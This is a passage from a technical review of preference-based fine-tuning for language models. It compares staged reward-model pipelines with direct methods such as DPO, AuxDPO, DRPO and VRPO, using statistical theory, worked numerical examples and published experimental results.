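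Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number δ to the implicit reward of each answer in the dataset during training. These numbers are meant to account for preferences that the policy can't represent. Without constraints, they might fit all the preferences by themselves, and the policy would then learn nothing. A penalty therefore pushes them towards reward changes that would not alter the best policy near the reference policy.

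In the three-answer example, this means δ must be the same for A and B. Since only differences matter, the true rewards can be written as 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. They then split exactly into implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0, and δ values of 1.5, 1.5 and 0. The policy now moves towards B even if most comparisons are between A and C. The guarantee relies on a large β, which keeps the policy close enough to the reference for a linear approximation to hold.

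The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. These are large gains for a small change to the loss. However, the researchers compared AuxDPO only with DPO and two other direct methods, so the results don't show whether it matches a staged pipeline. AuxDPO also gives an auditor no new way to score answers outside the training set, because δ is defined only for answers in it.

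### Why the policy has the harder target

The table doesn't show which row describes real language models. Shi and colleagues argue that when the reward model and the policy are networks of the same size, the policy is more likely to be the one that cannot be fitted exactly. Swamy and colleagues had already pointed out that the right probabilities for a policy's first word depend on every possible ending. When the objective includes a reference policy, those probabilities also depend on how likely the reference policy is to produce each ending.

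Let q(s, a) be the value of adding token a to a partly written answer s. If a ends the answer, q is simply the reward. Otherwise

q(s, a) = β log E[exp(q(s′, a′) / β)]

where s′ is the text with a added, and E averages over next tokens a′ drawn from the reference policy. The best policy chooses a with probability proportional to π_ref(a|s) · exp(q(s, a)/β).

Suppose β is 1, and an answer that opens with "Yes" gets a reward of 2 if a good reason follows and 0 if not. If the reference policy would supply a good reason 10% of the time, q for "Yes" is log(0.9 + 0.1e²), or about 0.49. If it would supply one half the time, q is about 1.43. People's preferences and the function a reward model has to learn are the same in both cases. But the policy has to learn a different value for its opening word, because q depends on both what people prefer and what the reference policy tends to write.

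This makes it plausible that the second row of the table, where the staged pipeline has the advantage, is the more common case. But this is an argument about complexity, and nobody has measured how far either network is from an exact fit. The argument also assumes that one reward function explains everyone's choices. If annotators disagree with each other or don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model can be misspecified however large it is.

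### How much data a simple reward saves

With limited data, a more complicated target increases estimation error even when the network can represent it. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) relates this error to the number of features. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d_R features and that the policy's log probabilities are, up to normalisation, a weighted sum of d_P features. With n comparisons, the estimation error of the staged pipeline shrinks in proportion to √(d_R/n), and that of DPO in proportion to d_P/(βn).

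At a fixed β, DPO's error shrinks faster as data accumulate. But Nika and colleagues judge policies by true reward alone, without the KL penalty, so a larger β also adds error by keeping the policy closer to the reference policy. β must be small enough to limit this error but large enough to keep d_P/(βn) small. The best β is of order √(d_P/n), and the total error is then of the same order. The two routes' errors then differ only because they use different numbers of features. If fitting the policy takes ten times as many features as fitting the reward, DPO's error is about three times as large.

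They also examine a reward that no weighted sum of the features can match. The bound for the staged pipeline then includes a constant equal to twice the largest error of the best available reward, and more data does not reduce it. The corresponding term for DPO shrinks if the developer lowers β as the data grow, provided that the policy class is adequate. This agrees with the third row of the table.

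Shi and colleagues find a gap even when both routes use the same number of features, d. In their task an answer has two tokens. The reward for the first depends on only k of the d features, so most of its weights are zero, and a method that uses this fact can learn them from less data. The policy's value for the first token also depends on what the reference policy is likely to write next, which in this task depends on all d features. Both routes receive the correct weights for the second token and have to learn only those for the first.

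Error here means the average squared mistake in the reward difference between the two answers in a pair. It is at most of order (k log d)/n for the explicit reward model and at least of order d/n for DPO.

In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, for example, d = 4,096. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Yao, He and Gastpar in which an effective reward model on frozen features used between 4.2% and 7.5% of them. At that sparsity, k would be between 172 and 307. The natural logarithm of 4,096 is about 8.3, so k log d would be between about 1,430 and 2,560. Ignoring constants, DPO's error would be 1.6 to 2.9 times the reward model's. The theorem allows a much larger gap when k is very small, but at the reported sparsity the log d factor cancels most of the benefit.

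The k log d / n rate behind this modest gain belongs to an estimator that finds the best-fitting set of at most k features, which is impractical when there are thousands to choose from. A practical alternative penalises the total size of the weights, but its guarantee is only of order √(k log d / n). The lower bound for DPO applies only when n is at least of order d², or about 17 million comparisons. At that size, again ignoring constants, the bound for the impractical estimator is roughly 0.0001, the lower bound for DPO is 0.00024, and the guarantee for the practical estimator is about 0.01. The practical estimator may do better than its guarantee, but the theorem doesn't establish that it beats DPO.

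A direct method built for this task could also avoid the lower bound. The part of the policy's target that depends on all the features comes from the reference policy and the second token's weights, and the learner has both. The method could calculate that part, subtract it, and look for a sparse remainder. So the theorem is better evidence that ordinary DPO hides a simple structure than that direct training can never use one.

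### Tests on a small model

Shi and colleagues checked these predictions on GPT-2-large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters, using PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human judgements about safety. For the tests of misspecification, they treated an existing reward model for harmlessness as the true reward so they could score any policy exactly. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. They used online DPO as the direct method and ran each experiment with three random seeds.

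The results matched the table. The staged pipeline did better with the true reward and a weakened policy, while DPO did better with a weakened reward model and a full policy. DPO also did better when the researchers weakened both, which they attribute to the reward model losing more of its capacity than the policy. With neither weakened, the staged pipeline's advantage grew as they scaled the reward up from 0.4 to 4. They had predicted this, because online DPO approximates the true objective well only when its errors in reward differences are small.

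These runs isolate the effect of capacity but are somewhat unrealistic. In the "strong reward" runs, the staged pipeline received the true reward instead of learning it from comparisons. The researchers also replaced PPO with a more stable regression loss and did little tuning.

A separate experiment on data efficiency compared an explicit reward model with a DPO policy, both trained from the same supervised model on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs. The comparison was run once with labels for which answer was better overall and once with labels for which was safer. As the number of pairs fell, the explicit reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label. This supports the claim that explicit rewards need less data, but it doesn't test the sparsity explanation, since neither model used a sparse estimator. The same pattern would appear if implicit rewards rely on superficial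 cues from individual tokens, as Razin and colleagues argue.

### Estimating first or deciding directly

Operations researchers study a similar choice. A shop that must order newspapers before it knows the day's demand can fit a probability distribution to past sales and then calculate the best order, a method called estimate-then-optimise. In integrated estimation, the shop instead chooses the distribution that leads to the order that would have cost least on past days. It can also skip the distribution and pick that order directly.

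Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, prove that if the family of distributions contains the true one, estimating first is best in large samples, integrated estimation is second, and skipping the distribution is last. The ranking applies to more than the average loss, since estimating first is no more likely than the other methods to exceed a loss of any given size. Estimating first does best because maximum likelihood uses data most efficiently when its model is right. When the true distribution lies outside the family, the order reverses.

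Real models are rarely exactly right or badly wrong. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, find that estimating the model first can still work better when the model is nearly right. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) describes a trade-off in the cases between these extremes. A slightly wrong model biases the decision but also makes it less sensitive to noise in the data, and which effect matters more depends on how wrong the model is.

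DPO fits choices by maximum likelihood, just as a reward model does, and never measures the value of the resulting policy. That is why it could settle on the reference policy in the three-answer example when a much better policy was available. DPO is therefore not integrated estimation, so the advantage of integrated estimation when the distribution is wrong doesn't imply that direct training is better whenever the reward model is wrong.

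Shi and colleagues assume that the policy can represent the best response to any reward in the class. They derive that a decision-aware reward model would then minimise the squared error in reward differences, averaged over pairs of answers from the policy that the reward model itself produces. Ordinary reward modelling and offline DPO instead fit pairs collected beforehand. To measure the error on the trained policy's own answers, a developer would need new judgements of those answers, whichever method produced the policy.

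## The reward as a quantity estimated only in passing: semiparametric results

If the reward is estimated only to find a good policy, it is what statisticians call a nuisance estimate. Medical researchers and economists have used such estimates for decades, and have worked out when an analyst can do without one and how much error a bad one adds to the final result.

### An example from medicine

Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a mild form of a disease and half have a severe form. Doctors give a drug to 20% of the mild patients and 80% of the severe ones. With the drug, 90% of mild patients and 50% of severe patients recover, so 70% would recover if everyone took it. But among the patients who took it, only 58% recovered, because most of them had the severe form.

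An analyst can correct for this with an outcome model, which predicts how likely each kind of patient is to recover with the drug, and average its predictions over all patients. Alternatively, the analyst can weight each treated patient by one over their chance of getting the drug, so that each treated mild patient counts as 5 patients and each treated severe patient as 1.25. Either correction gives 70% if its inputs are right. The outcome model and the treatment chances are both nuisance estimates.

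A doubly robust estimator uses both the outcome model and the treatment chances. It starts with the model's average prediction and adds the weighted average of its errors on treated patients. Suppose the model wrongly predicts 60% for everyone. That is 30 points too low for mild patients and 10 points too high for severe ones, so the correction adds 10 points and the estimate is 70% again. If the model is right and the treatment chances are wrong, the errors average out to zero whatever the weights. The estimate fails only when both are wrong. If the model predicts 60% for everyone and the treatment chance is set at 50% for everyone, the estimate is 58%, no better than the raw figure.

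If the analyst knows the treatment chances, weighting alone gives the right answer with enough data, but adding an outcome model can make the estimate more precise. With 1,000 patients, the weighted estimate has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Adding the correct outcome model reduces it to 2.1 points, and even the bad model reduces it to 2.5. The 2.1 points are the semiparametric efficiency bound, the smallest large-sample error that a well-behaved estimator can have when the analyst assumes nothing about how recovery depends on the kind of patient. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) explains that statisticians calculate such bounds from the efficient influence function, which measures how the quantity being estimated responds to a small change in the distribution of the data.

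In preference training, the policy that generated the answers corresponds to the doctors, since it determines which answers people judge. A reward or preference model corresponds to the outcome model. Developers are often better placed than the analyst because, if their own model generated the answers, they know its probabilities exactly.

### When the link function is unknown

Kallus instead treats the link function as the nuisance. This function turns a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred, and DPO and most reward models assume that it is logistic. One of the link functions in Kallus's experiments is nearly flat around zero. Under it, an answer whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred 56% of the time, rising to 94% when the difference is 2.

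Suppose two prompts each have two answers that are equally likely under the reference policy. The better answer's reward is higher by 1 on the first prompt and by 2 on the second. Fitting the choices with DPO's logistic curve gives estimated gaps of 0.24 and 2.76, so the second gap appears more than eleven times as large as the first when it is only twice as large. Kallus limits the average KL divergence to a fixed budget instead of penalizing it. With a budget of 0.2, the best policy would give the better answer 72% of the time on the first prompt and 87% on the second. DPO's policy gives it 55% and 91% of the time, and its gain in reward is about 8% smaller than the best policy's.

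The approach starts from DPO's expression for the reward, β times the log ratio plus a constant for each prompt. For any policy π, define the index of a pair of answers as

t = log(π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₀|x) / π_ref(y₀|x))

If Φ is the true link function, the probability that y₁ beats y₀ is Φ(βt), where t is the best policy's index. The prompt and the two answers affect the choice only through the single number t, so econometricians call this a single-index model. Since Φ is unknown, β can be absorbed into it, leaving an unknown increasing curve Ψ(t). The learner then looks for a policy and a curve that together explain the choices, without a separate reward model.

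Kallus shows that even when the curve is unknown, the comparisons limit which policies can fit, as long as they are varied enough and there are at least three possible answers. Suppose answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. On the flat curve, A beats B 56% of the time, B beats C 56% of the time, and A beats C 94% of the time. On a logistic curve, the first two figures would imply 62% for the third. The index from A to C must equal the sum of the indices from A to B and from B to C, so the three figures together reveal the shape of the curve. The KL budget sets the overall scale of the index, which the figures don't reveal. After training, the developer adjusts β on held-out prompts until the policy uses the whole budget.

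### Three ways to learn the policy

Kallus's profiled learner sorts the recorded pairs by their index under a candidate policy and fits the non-decreasing curve that best predicts the choices. It then picks the policy whose curve fits best. The idea comes from Stephen Cosslett's 1983 paper on yes-or-no choices, *Distribution-Free Maximum Likelihood Estimator of the Binary Choice Model*. Kallus proves that the learned policy converges to the best one, but does not show how fast. The method can also be hard to optimise, because fitting a new curve for every policy makes the objective rough.

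The orthogonalised learner instead uses a smooth regression of the choices on the index, following Roger Klein and Richard Spady's 1993 paper, *An Efficient Semiparametric Estimator for Binary Response Models*. With this learner, small errors in the curve have only a second-order effect on the policy. An error of 0.1 in the curve adds about 0.01 to the error in the policy, and if the curve is smooth enough, this contribution becomes negligible as data accumulate. But the regression may slope downwards, so the objective can't distinguish the best policy from one that favours the worst answers. Kallus resolves this by checking whether the index rises or falls with people's choices.

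The ranking learner avoids estimating the curve. It takes one comparison that y₁ won and another that y₀ won, and tries to give the first a higher index. In practice, Kallus replaces this all-or-nothing criterion with a smooth loss. If sᵢ is the amount by which the log ratio of the preferred answer exceeds that of the rejected answer in record i, the loss for records i and j is

log(1 + exp(−sᵢ − sⱼ))

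This is DPO's loss with β = 1, applied to the sum of two leads. The convergence theorem covers the original criterion but not this smooth version.

For simple policy classes, the errors of the orthogonalised and ranking learners shrink roughly as √(log n / n), where n is the number of comparisons. For richer classes, the orthogonalised learner's guarantee is of order n^(−1/(2+p)), where p measures how rich the class is, from 0 to 2. At p = 2, halving the error takes 16 times as much data. Under comparable conditions, the ranking learner's guarantee is only n^(−1/12), so halving the error could take 4,096 times as much.

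None of these results establishes that a learner is efficient. Cosslett derived an efficiency bound for models with a fixed number of coefficients, and Klein and Spady's estimator reaches it. Kallus's policies can be far more flexible, and the analysis gives rates of convergence but no corresponding bound on how well any method could do.

### How the unknown-link methods perform

Kallus first tested the learners on simulated prompts with ten possible answers each, using a small neural network as the policy and 1,000 runs of 1,000 comparisons. The link started out logistic and became gradually flatter around zero. All the methods did well with the logistic link. As the curve flattened, average reward fell for both DPO and the ranking learner, whose smooth loss is itself logistic, although the ranking learner held up better when the change was small. The profiled learner did less well overall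 but was little affected by the shape of the curve. The orthogonalised learner did best throughout.

The second experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The model wrote two answers to each prompt, and an existing reward model supplied the "true" rewards from which Kallus simulated the choices. The pattern was similar, except that the orthogonalised and profiled learners were noisier and the ranking learner was the most stable. Because there were only four runs per setting, Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively. Both experiments generate choices from a single-index model, so they test whether the learners can handle an unfamiliar curve, but not whether people's choices follow any such model.

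The theory also assumes that the network can represent the best policy. If it can't, Kallus concedes, the choices still follow a single-index model, but none of the available policies can express the right index. Each of the three learners then converges on its own best approximation, and these may differ. A learner may select an index that fits people's choices well but produces a worse policy, the problem that Shi and colleagues demonstrated for DPO.

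This work is therefore a better argument against assuming a logistic link than against fitting a reward model. It shows that direct training can work when the link is unknown, but a developer could also fit an explicit reward model with an unknown link. Kallus compares the new learners only with DPO, so the experiments don't show whether they would do better than such a reward model.

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) avoids having to know the link function in a different way. It makes a small random change to the policy's parameters, and a judge repeatedly compares outputs from the old and new policies. If the new policy wins most comparisons, training moves the parameters in the direction of the change, and otherwise in the opposite direction. Because the update depends only on which policy is better, the link function just has to be increasing, smooth and symmetric, with a positive slope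 at zero.

The judge compares batches because single outputs can mislead. Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 1, while another earns 5 with probability 40% and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2. A reliable judge comparing single outputs would prefer the worse policy 60% of the time, but one comparing the averages of two batches of 100 would almost always prefer the better policy. Zhang and Ying prove that the method converges, though only to a policy that small changes can't improve, which may not be the best one. The bound on the error grows with the square root of the number of parameters, and for a model with 600 million parameters that root is about 24,500. The method also avoids estimating the reward only by using far more feedback, since every step needs new judgements.

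### Estimating how often a policy wins

In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) apply the reasoning of the medical example to preferences. They first evaluate a fixed policy π by its total preference, the probability that an answer from π beats one from the reference policy. This measure doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry model.

In each record, the two answers y₁ and y₂ come from the reference policy, and Z is 1 if y₁ won and 0 if y₂ won. Let ĝ(y, y′) be a preference model's estimate of the probability that y beats y′, and let w(y) be the probability of y under π divided by its estimated probability under the reference policy. Xu and colleagues consider three estimators, each averaged over the records:

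- Direct: ½[ĝ(y, y₁) + ĝ(y, y₂)], with y drawn from π
- Importance-weighted: ½[w(y₁)Z + w(y₂)(1 − Z)]
- Combined: the direct estimate plus ½[w(y₁) − w(y₂)] · [Z − ĝ(y₁, y₂)]

The direct estimator relies on the preference model, and the importance-weighted one relies on the reference policy. The combined estimator's correction depends on how far the preference model's predictions are from the recorded choices.

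In the earlier example, answers A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 0 and 2. With β set to 1, the best policy beats the reference policy 60% of the time. The table gives the values the estimators approach with unlimited data. The wrong preference model gives each answer a 50% chance of winning any comparison, and the wrong reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third.

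| Preference model | Reference policy | Direct | Importance-weighted | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.600 | 0.573 | 0.600 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.563 |

Developers who know the policy that wrote the answers can therefore get the right value in the limit with the importance-weighted estimator, without a reward or preference model. The estimator that reaches the efficiency bound does contain a preference model, but it tolerates errors in that model. In this example, with the right reference policy and 10,000 comparisons, the importance-weighted estimate has a standard error of 0.38 percentage points. The combined estimate has a standard error of 0.22 points with the right preference model and 0.23 with the one that always gives 50%. Most of the gain here comes from the form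 of the estimator, which sets the weight of the losing answer against that of the winner, and little comes from the model's accuracy.

Xu and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the combined estimator equals the efficiency bound plus extra terms, one of which is on the order of the preference model's squared error times the reference policy's squared error. The bound shrinks as 1/n. With 10,000 comparisons and both errors equal to 0.1, the product term is 0.0001, the same as 1/n, so bias contributes about as much to the estimator's error as noise does. The estimator reaches the bound only if the product of the two errors shrinks faster than 1/√n, for instance if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4).

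They checked this on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true preferences. A policy trained with DPO beat its reference policy 68.1% of the time. In the runs with a 7-billion-parameter model and 3,000 comparisons, the typical error (root mean squared error) was 2.0 percentage points when both nuisance estimates were right. It was 12.9 points when the preference model returned random numbers, 9.2 points when the reference policy was wrong, and 21.4 points when both were wrong.

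Getting one estimate right clearly helps, but less than the theorem might suggest. With the random preference model, the error barely changed between 2,000 and 3,000 comparisons, when it should have been shrinking towards zero. This is probably because the researchers capped the weights at 100, which keeps a few records from dominating the estimate but introduces a bias that more data can't remove. Large weights are hard to avoid with long answers. A policy that makes every token 5% more likely than the reference policy does gives a 100-token answer a weight of about 131.

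### From evaluating a policy to learning one

To learn a policy, Xu and colleagues maximise the combined estimate minus a KL penalty, a method they call doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO). They prove that even when the Bradley-Terry model fails, the learned policy's total preference approaches the highest in its class if either nuisance estimate is right and the penalty shrinks to zero. When the model holds, they derive upper bounds on how far each method's average reward falls short of the best possible. The table uses v for the complexity of the policy class and leaves out constants and the terms that depend only on β or on v/n.

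| Method | Sampling term | Term from nuisance errors | Nuisance term when both errors are 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | √(v/n) | Reward error | 0.1 |
| DPO | √(v/n)/β | Reference-policy error | 0.1 |
| DRPO | √(v/n) | Product of the two | 0.01 |

With 10,000 comparisons and v equal to 1, √(v/n) is 0.01, so the total is 0.11 for PPO and 0.02 for DRPO. DPO's total is somewhat above PPO's because its sampling term is divided by a small β. DRPO therefore needs both estimates to be only roughly right, while the totals for PPO and DPO include the full error of the one estimate each relies on.

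That comparison depends on how large the errors are. The reference-policy error is relative, so it can exceed 1. If the estimated reference policy typically assigns answers four times their true probability, the error is about 3. A reward error of 0.1 then gives DRPO a nuisance term of 0.3, larger than PPO's 0.1. If the developer knows the reference policy exactly, the nuisance terms for both DPO and DRPO disappear, and DRPO's advantage over DPO in these bounds is at most the difference in their sampling terms.

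An upper bound also limits how badly a method can do, but the method may do better than that. Xu and colleagues argue that their bounds are tight, partly because the sampling terms for PPO and DPO match lower bounds from Nika and colleagues. They also describe settings in which a fixed error in the reference policy leaves DPO with a loss that never disappears. But this doesn't happen in every case. In the three-answer example, suppose the developer puts equal thirds into the DPO loss instead of the true reference probabilities. If the policy can be any distribution, DPO still learns the correct differences in reward and only applies them to a different starting point. The resulting policy has an average reward of 1.58, compared with 1.375 with the correct reference, because the wrong reference gives C, the best answer, a higher starting probability.

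With 10,000 comparisons, the sampling term √(v/n) would be about 390 if v were as large as the parameter count of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A bound that large could not predict how a real language model will perform, so the case for DRPO also needs experiments.

Xu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. DRPO, using a Bradley-Terry preference model, beat seven variants of DPO, with win rates ranging from 57.5% against ORPO to 98.5% against IPO. It also clearly beat standard DPO and PPO. In dialogue, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the same version won 57% of comparisons with PPO and performed about as well as DPO. A version with a more general preference model, which doesn't assume that every answer has a single reward, did best.

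The comparison with PPO in dialogue is the most informative, because both methods used the same reward model. DRPO and DPO differ in more than the estimator. DRPO samples two or three fresh answers per prompt during training and scores them with a preference model, while DPO uses only the recorded pairs, so some of DRPO's advantage may come from training on its own answers. The training code also limits the weights to between 0.04 and 2.5, which makes training more stable but moves the algorithm further from the estimator in the theorems.

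### Less noise around the same target

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, use an extra preference model to improve either DPO or an explicit reward model. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), assumes the developer knows the reference policy. It starts with the usual loss on the recorded choices, subtracts the loss the extra model predicts for those same pairs, and adds the loss it predicts for new pairs drawn from the reference policy. The two predictions cancel on average, so they don't change the target of training, but they remove some of the noise that comes from which pairs happened to be in the dataset.

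Ye and colleagues prove that this correction reduces the variance of the fitted parameters when the main model is misspecified. When the main model is right, there is no large-sample gain, because the part of the noise that the correction could remove is already zero. An extra preference model is therefore most useful when the main model is too simple. Even then, VRPO converges to the same imperfect policy as the original method, only with less noise, so the loss caused by misspecification remains.

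In dialogue, GPT-4o-mini preferred VRPO's answers to DPO's between 78% and 81% of the time, depending on how randomly the models sampled their answers. The gains in summarisation were modest. VRPO used a different loss function in the dialogue experiment, but DPO did worse when given that loss, so the loss alone doesn't explain the result. In a finding that goes beyond the theory, VRPO also beat DPO on simulated film-review preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward could explain, even when the extra model was built from DPO's own implicit reward. Ye and colleagues suspect that DPO had fitted the preferences poorly. If so, the gain came from correcting incomplete training, which the large-sample theory assumes doesn't occur.

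### Whether any method learns policies efficiently

Reaching the efficiency bound when evaluating one policy doesn't guarantee efficient learning, because a learning method has to choose among many policies and may pick one whose value it has overestimated. *Semi-Parametric Efficient Policy Learning with Continuous Actions* (2019) explains that when two policies are almost equally good, a noisy estimate for one of them can easily mislead the learner. Its bound on the loss from choosing the wrong policy therefore depends on the variance of the value estimates. But if the set of policies is too large, part of the bound remains even when that variance is zero.

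*Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2017) also links efficient estimates of value to better guarantees for learning, in problems such as choosing whom to treat. It cites Kitagawa and Tetenov's earlier result that one can learn a good policy at a rate of 1/√n by weighting alone when the treatment probabilities are known. An outcome model is therefore optional for learning in that setting too, and its benefit is to improve the constants in the bound or to protect against not knowing the probabilities.

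Most later work on preferences establishes efficiency only for evaluation. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) gives an estimator that reaches the efficiency bound for comparing language models, and *Fisher Random Walk* (2025) derives a bound for comparisons whose outcome depends on the prompt. *Preference-based Conditional Treatment Effects and Policy Learning* (2026) also chooses the policy with the highest corrected value. In its experiments, the correction improved policies when combined with a method that already optimised estimated value, but the efficiency result applies to the value estimate, not the chosen policy.

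The closest result for learning comes from *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), which derives an upper bound on the loss of a policy trained with DPO and a lower bound on the loss of a policy from any estimator. Both bounds depend on the same measure of how informative the chosen pairs are, so in this setting DPO's guarantee improves with better pairs in the same way as the theoretical limit. This is evidence against the view that direct training necessarily wastes information. But the paper assumes a family of policies with a fixed set of parameters, so it doesn't settle the case where the link or the preferences are unrestricted. The result is also compatible with Shi and colleagues' finding that explicit reward models have an advantage when the reward depends on only a few features.

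## Experiments that compare staged and direct training

In theory, staged training should do better in some cases and direct training in others. Since 2023, researchers have trained language models both ways to see which does better in practice, and their early results disagreed. Much of the disagreement comes from other factors that change along with the use of a reward model: whether the policy trains on newly generated answers, how good the scorer is, how carefully the researchers tuned each method, and how much computing power each method used.

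When a reward model labels the fresh answers, as is common, online DPO is a staged pipeline with a different optimiser, although papers often count it as a direct method because it uses the DPO loss. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) similarly classes reinforcement learning on fresh answers as a form of offline learning, because the rewards come from a model fitted to old data. When online DPO beats offline DPO, the gain could come from the fresh answers, the scorer, or the combination.

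### The first comparisons

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they compared it with PPO. In their film-review task, GPT-2-large had to continue a review in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence. It also beat a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's own scores. That version had no reward-model error, so its lower reward must have come from PPO itself or the way they ran it.

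In the summarisation task, both methods started from the same 6-billion-parameter model, GPT-J. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and preferred PPO's 57% of the time, although the researchers had hardly tuned DPO. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the figures were 36% and 26%. People who compared the two models' Reddit summaries directly preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54% of the time when its instructions mentioned conciseness and 47% when they did not, so changing the judge's instructions reversed the result. In the dialogue task, the researchers couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to do better than Pythia 2.8B without preference training, so they compared DPO with best-of-128 sampling instead, as a stand-in for PPO.

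A year later, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, reported the opposite. They trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, a set of about 170,000 human comparisons of assistant answers. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers to offline DPO's in 42% of comparisons, preferred DPO's in 30%, and called the rest ties. PPO still won, by 36% to 28%, when they ran DPO on the policy's own answers with a learned reward model labelling them.

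"Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?" attributes some of PPO's poor reputation to bad tuning. Its version of PPO normalises each answer's advantage (how much better it scored than expected), uses large batches, and lets the reference policy slowly follow the trained one. On introductory programming problems, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 38.6% before reinforcement learning, 18.0% after plain PPO, and 44.4% after PPO with all three changes. Testing only plain PPO would have suggested that reinforcement learning was harmful. Tuning mattered far less in dialogue, where the score from a separate evaluation model rose from 0.706 with plain PPO to 0.718 with the changes. Both scores were higher than the 0.678 for DPO trained on fresh answers.

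The study also found large gaps in programming. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, PPO solved 22.4%, DPO on sampled programs solved 3.2%, and offline DPO solved none. But test cases supplied both the reward for PPO and the labels for DPO, so these results compare two ways of using a programmed reward and don't involve a learned reward model.

The safety experiment is more relevant, and it shows how much a result can depend on the starting point. PPO raised the share of safe answers to 99.5%, while offline DPO reached only 55.4%. Supervised training of the starting model on safe answers from the same dataset raised DPO's share to 71.8%, and removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe raised it further to 95.8%. These two changes closed about 40 points of the 44-point gap without a reward model, but PPO had needed neither, and its answers were also much more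 helpful.

Their explanation for DPO's fragility concerns the KL penalty more than the scorer. Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B equal probability and never gives C, and the only comparison prefers A to B. Any policy that never gives B minimises the DPO loss, including one that gives C 90% of the time. PPO's objective rules out that policy because it averages the penalty over the policy's own answers, and the penalty is infinite for any answer the reference policy never gives.

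### The same comparisons for both methods

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on the same labelled data. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an openly documented model, and used a reward model of the same size for PPO. They repeated the comparison on five preference datasets, with at most 60,908 pairs each, and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

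| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on every dataset, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. Switching the training data from Chatbot Arena to UltraFeedback improved DPO by 6.3 points, nine times the average gain from switching to PPO.

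PPO led DPO by an average of 2.9 points in coding and 2.3 in safety, and trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. But the safety lead comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, where volunteers often preferred toxic answers and PPO scored 12.1 points higher than DPO. On the other four datasets, PPO was slightly behind in safety on average. PPO led in coding on all five datasets.

This is a fair test of the two methods as wholes, but PPO uses fresh answers as well as an explicit reward. To study the explicit reward separately, Ivison and colleagues kept PPO and changed the reward model. Enlarging it from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the best policy's average score from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of that gain came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. Training the smaller reward model on a broader mix of data raised its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test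 of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy's average fell from 62.2 to 61.6.

An explicit reward also lets PPO train on prompts that have no human comparisons, because the scorer can judge the answers. In the same experiments, training with GSM8K's own training questions as prompts and a 70-billion-parameter scorer raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. Weaker scorers performed poorly on prompts unlike their training data, and adding a general mix of mathematics and coding prompts didn't raise the overall average.

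### Fresh answers and the scorer

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the same loss function for offline and online training. This was IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected answers rather than the largest possible one. An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled four public datasets in place of human judges. In the offline runs, a 770-million-parameter policy trained directly on those labels. In the online runs, a second preference model of the same size learned from the labels and then judged new answers from the policy.

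Online training did better than offline training at almost every KL divergence and peaked higher on all four datasets, most clearly in summarisation and helpfulness. Tuning doesn't seem to explain this, because the offline results pooled runs with several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths, while the online runs used one setting, which earlier work had tuned on the summarisation data.

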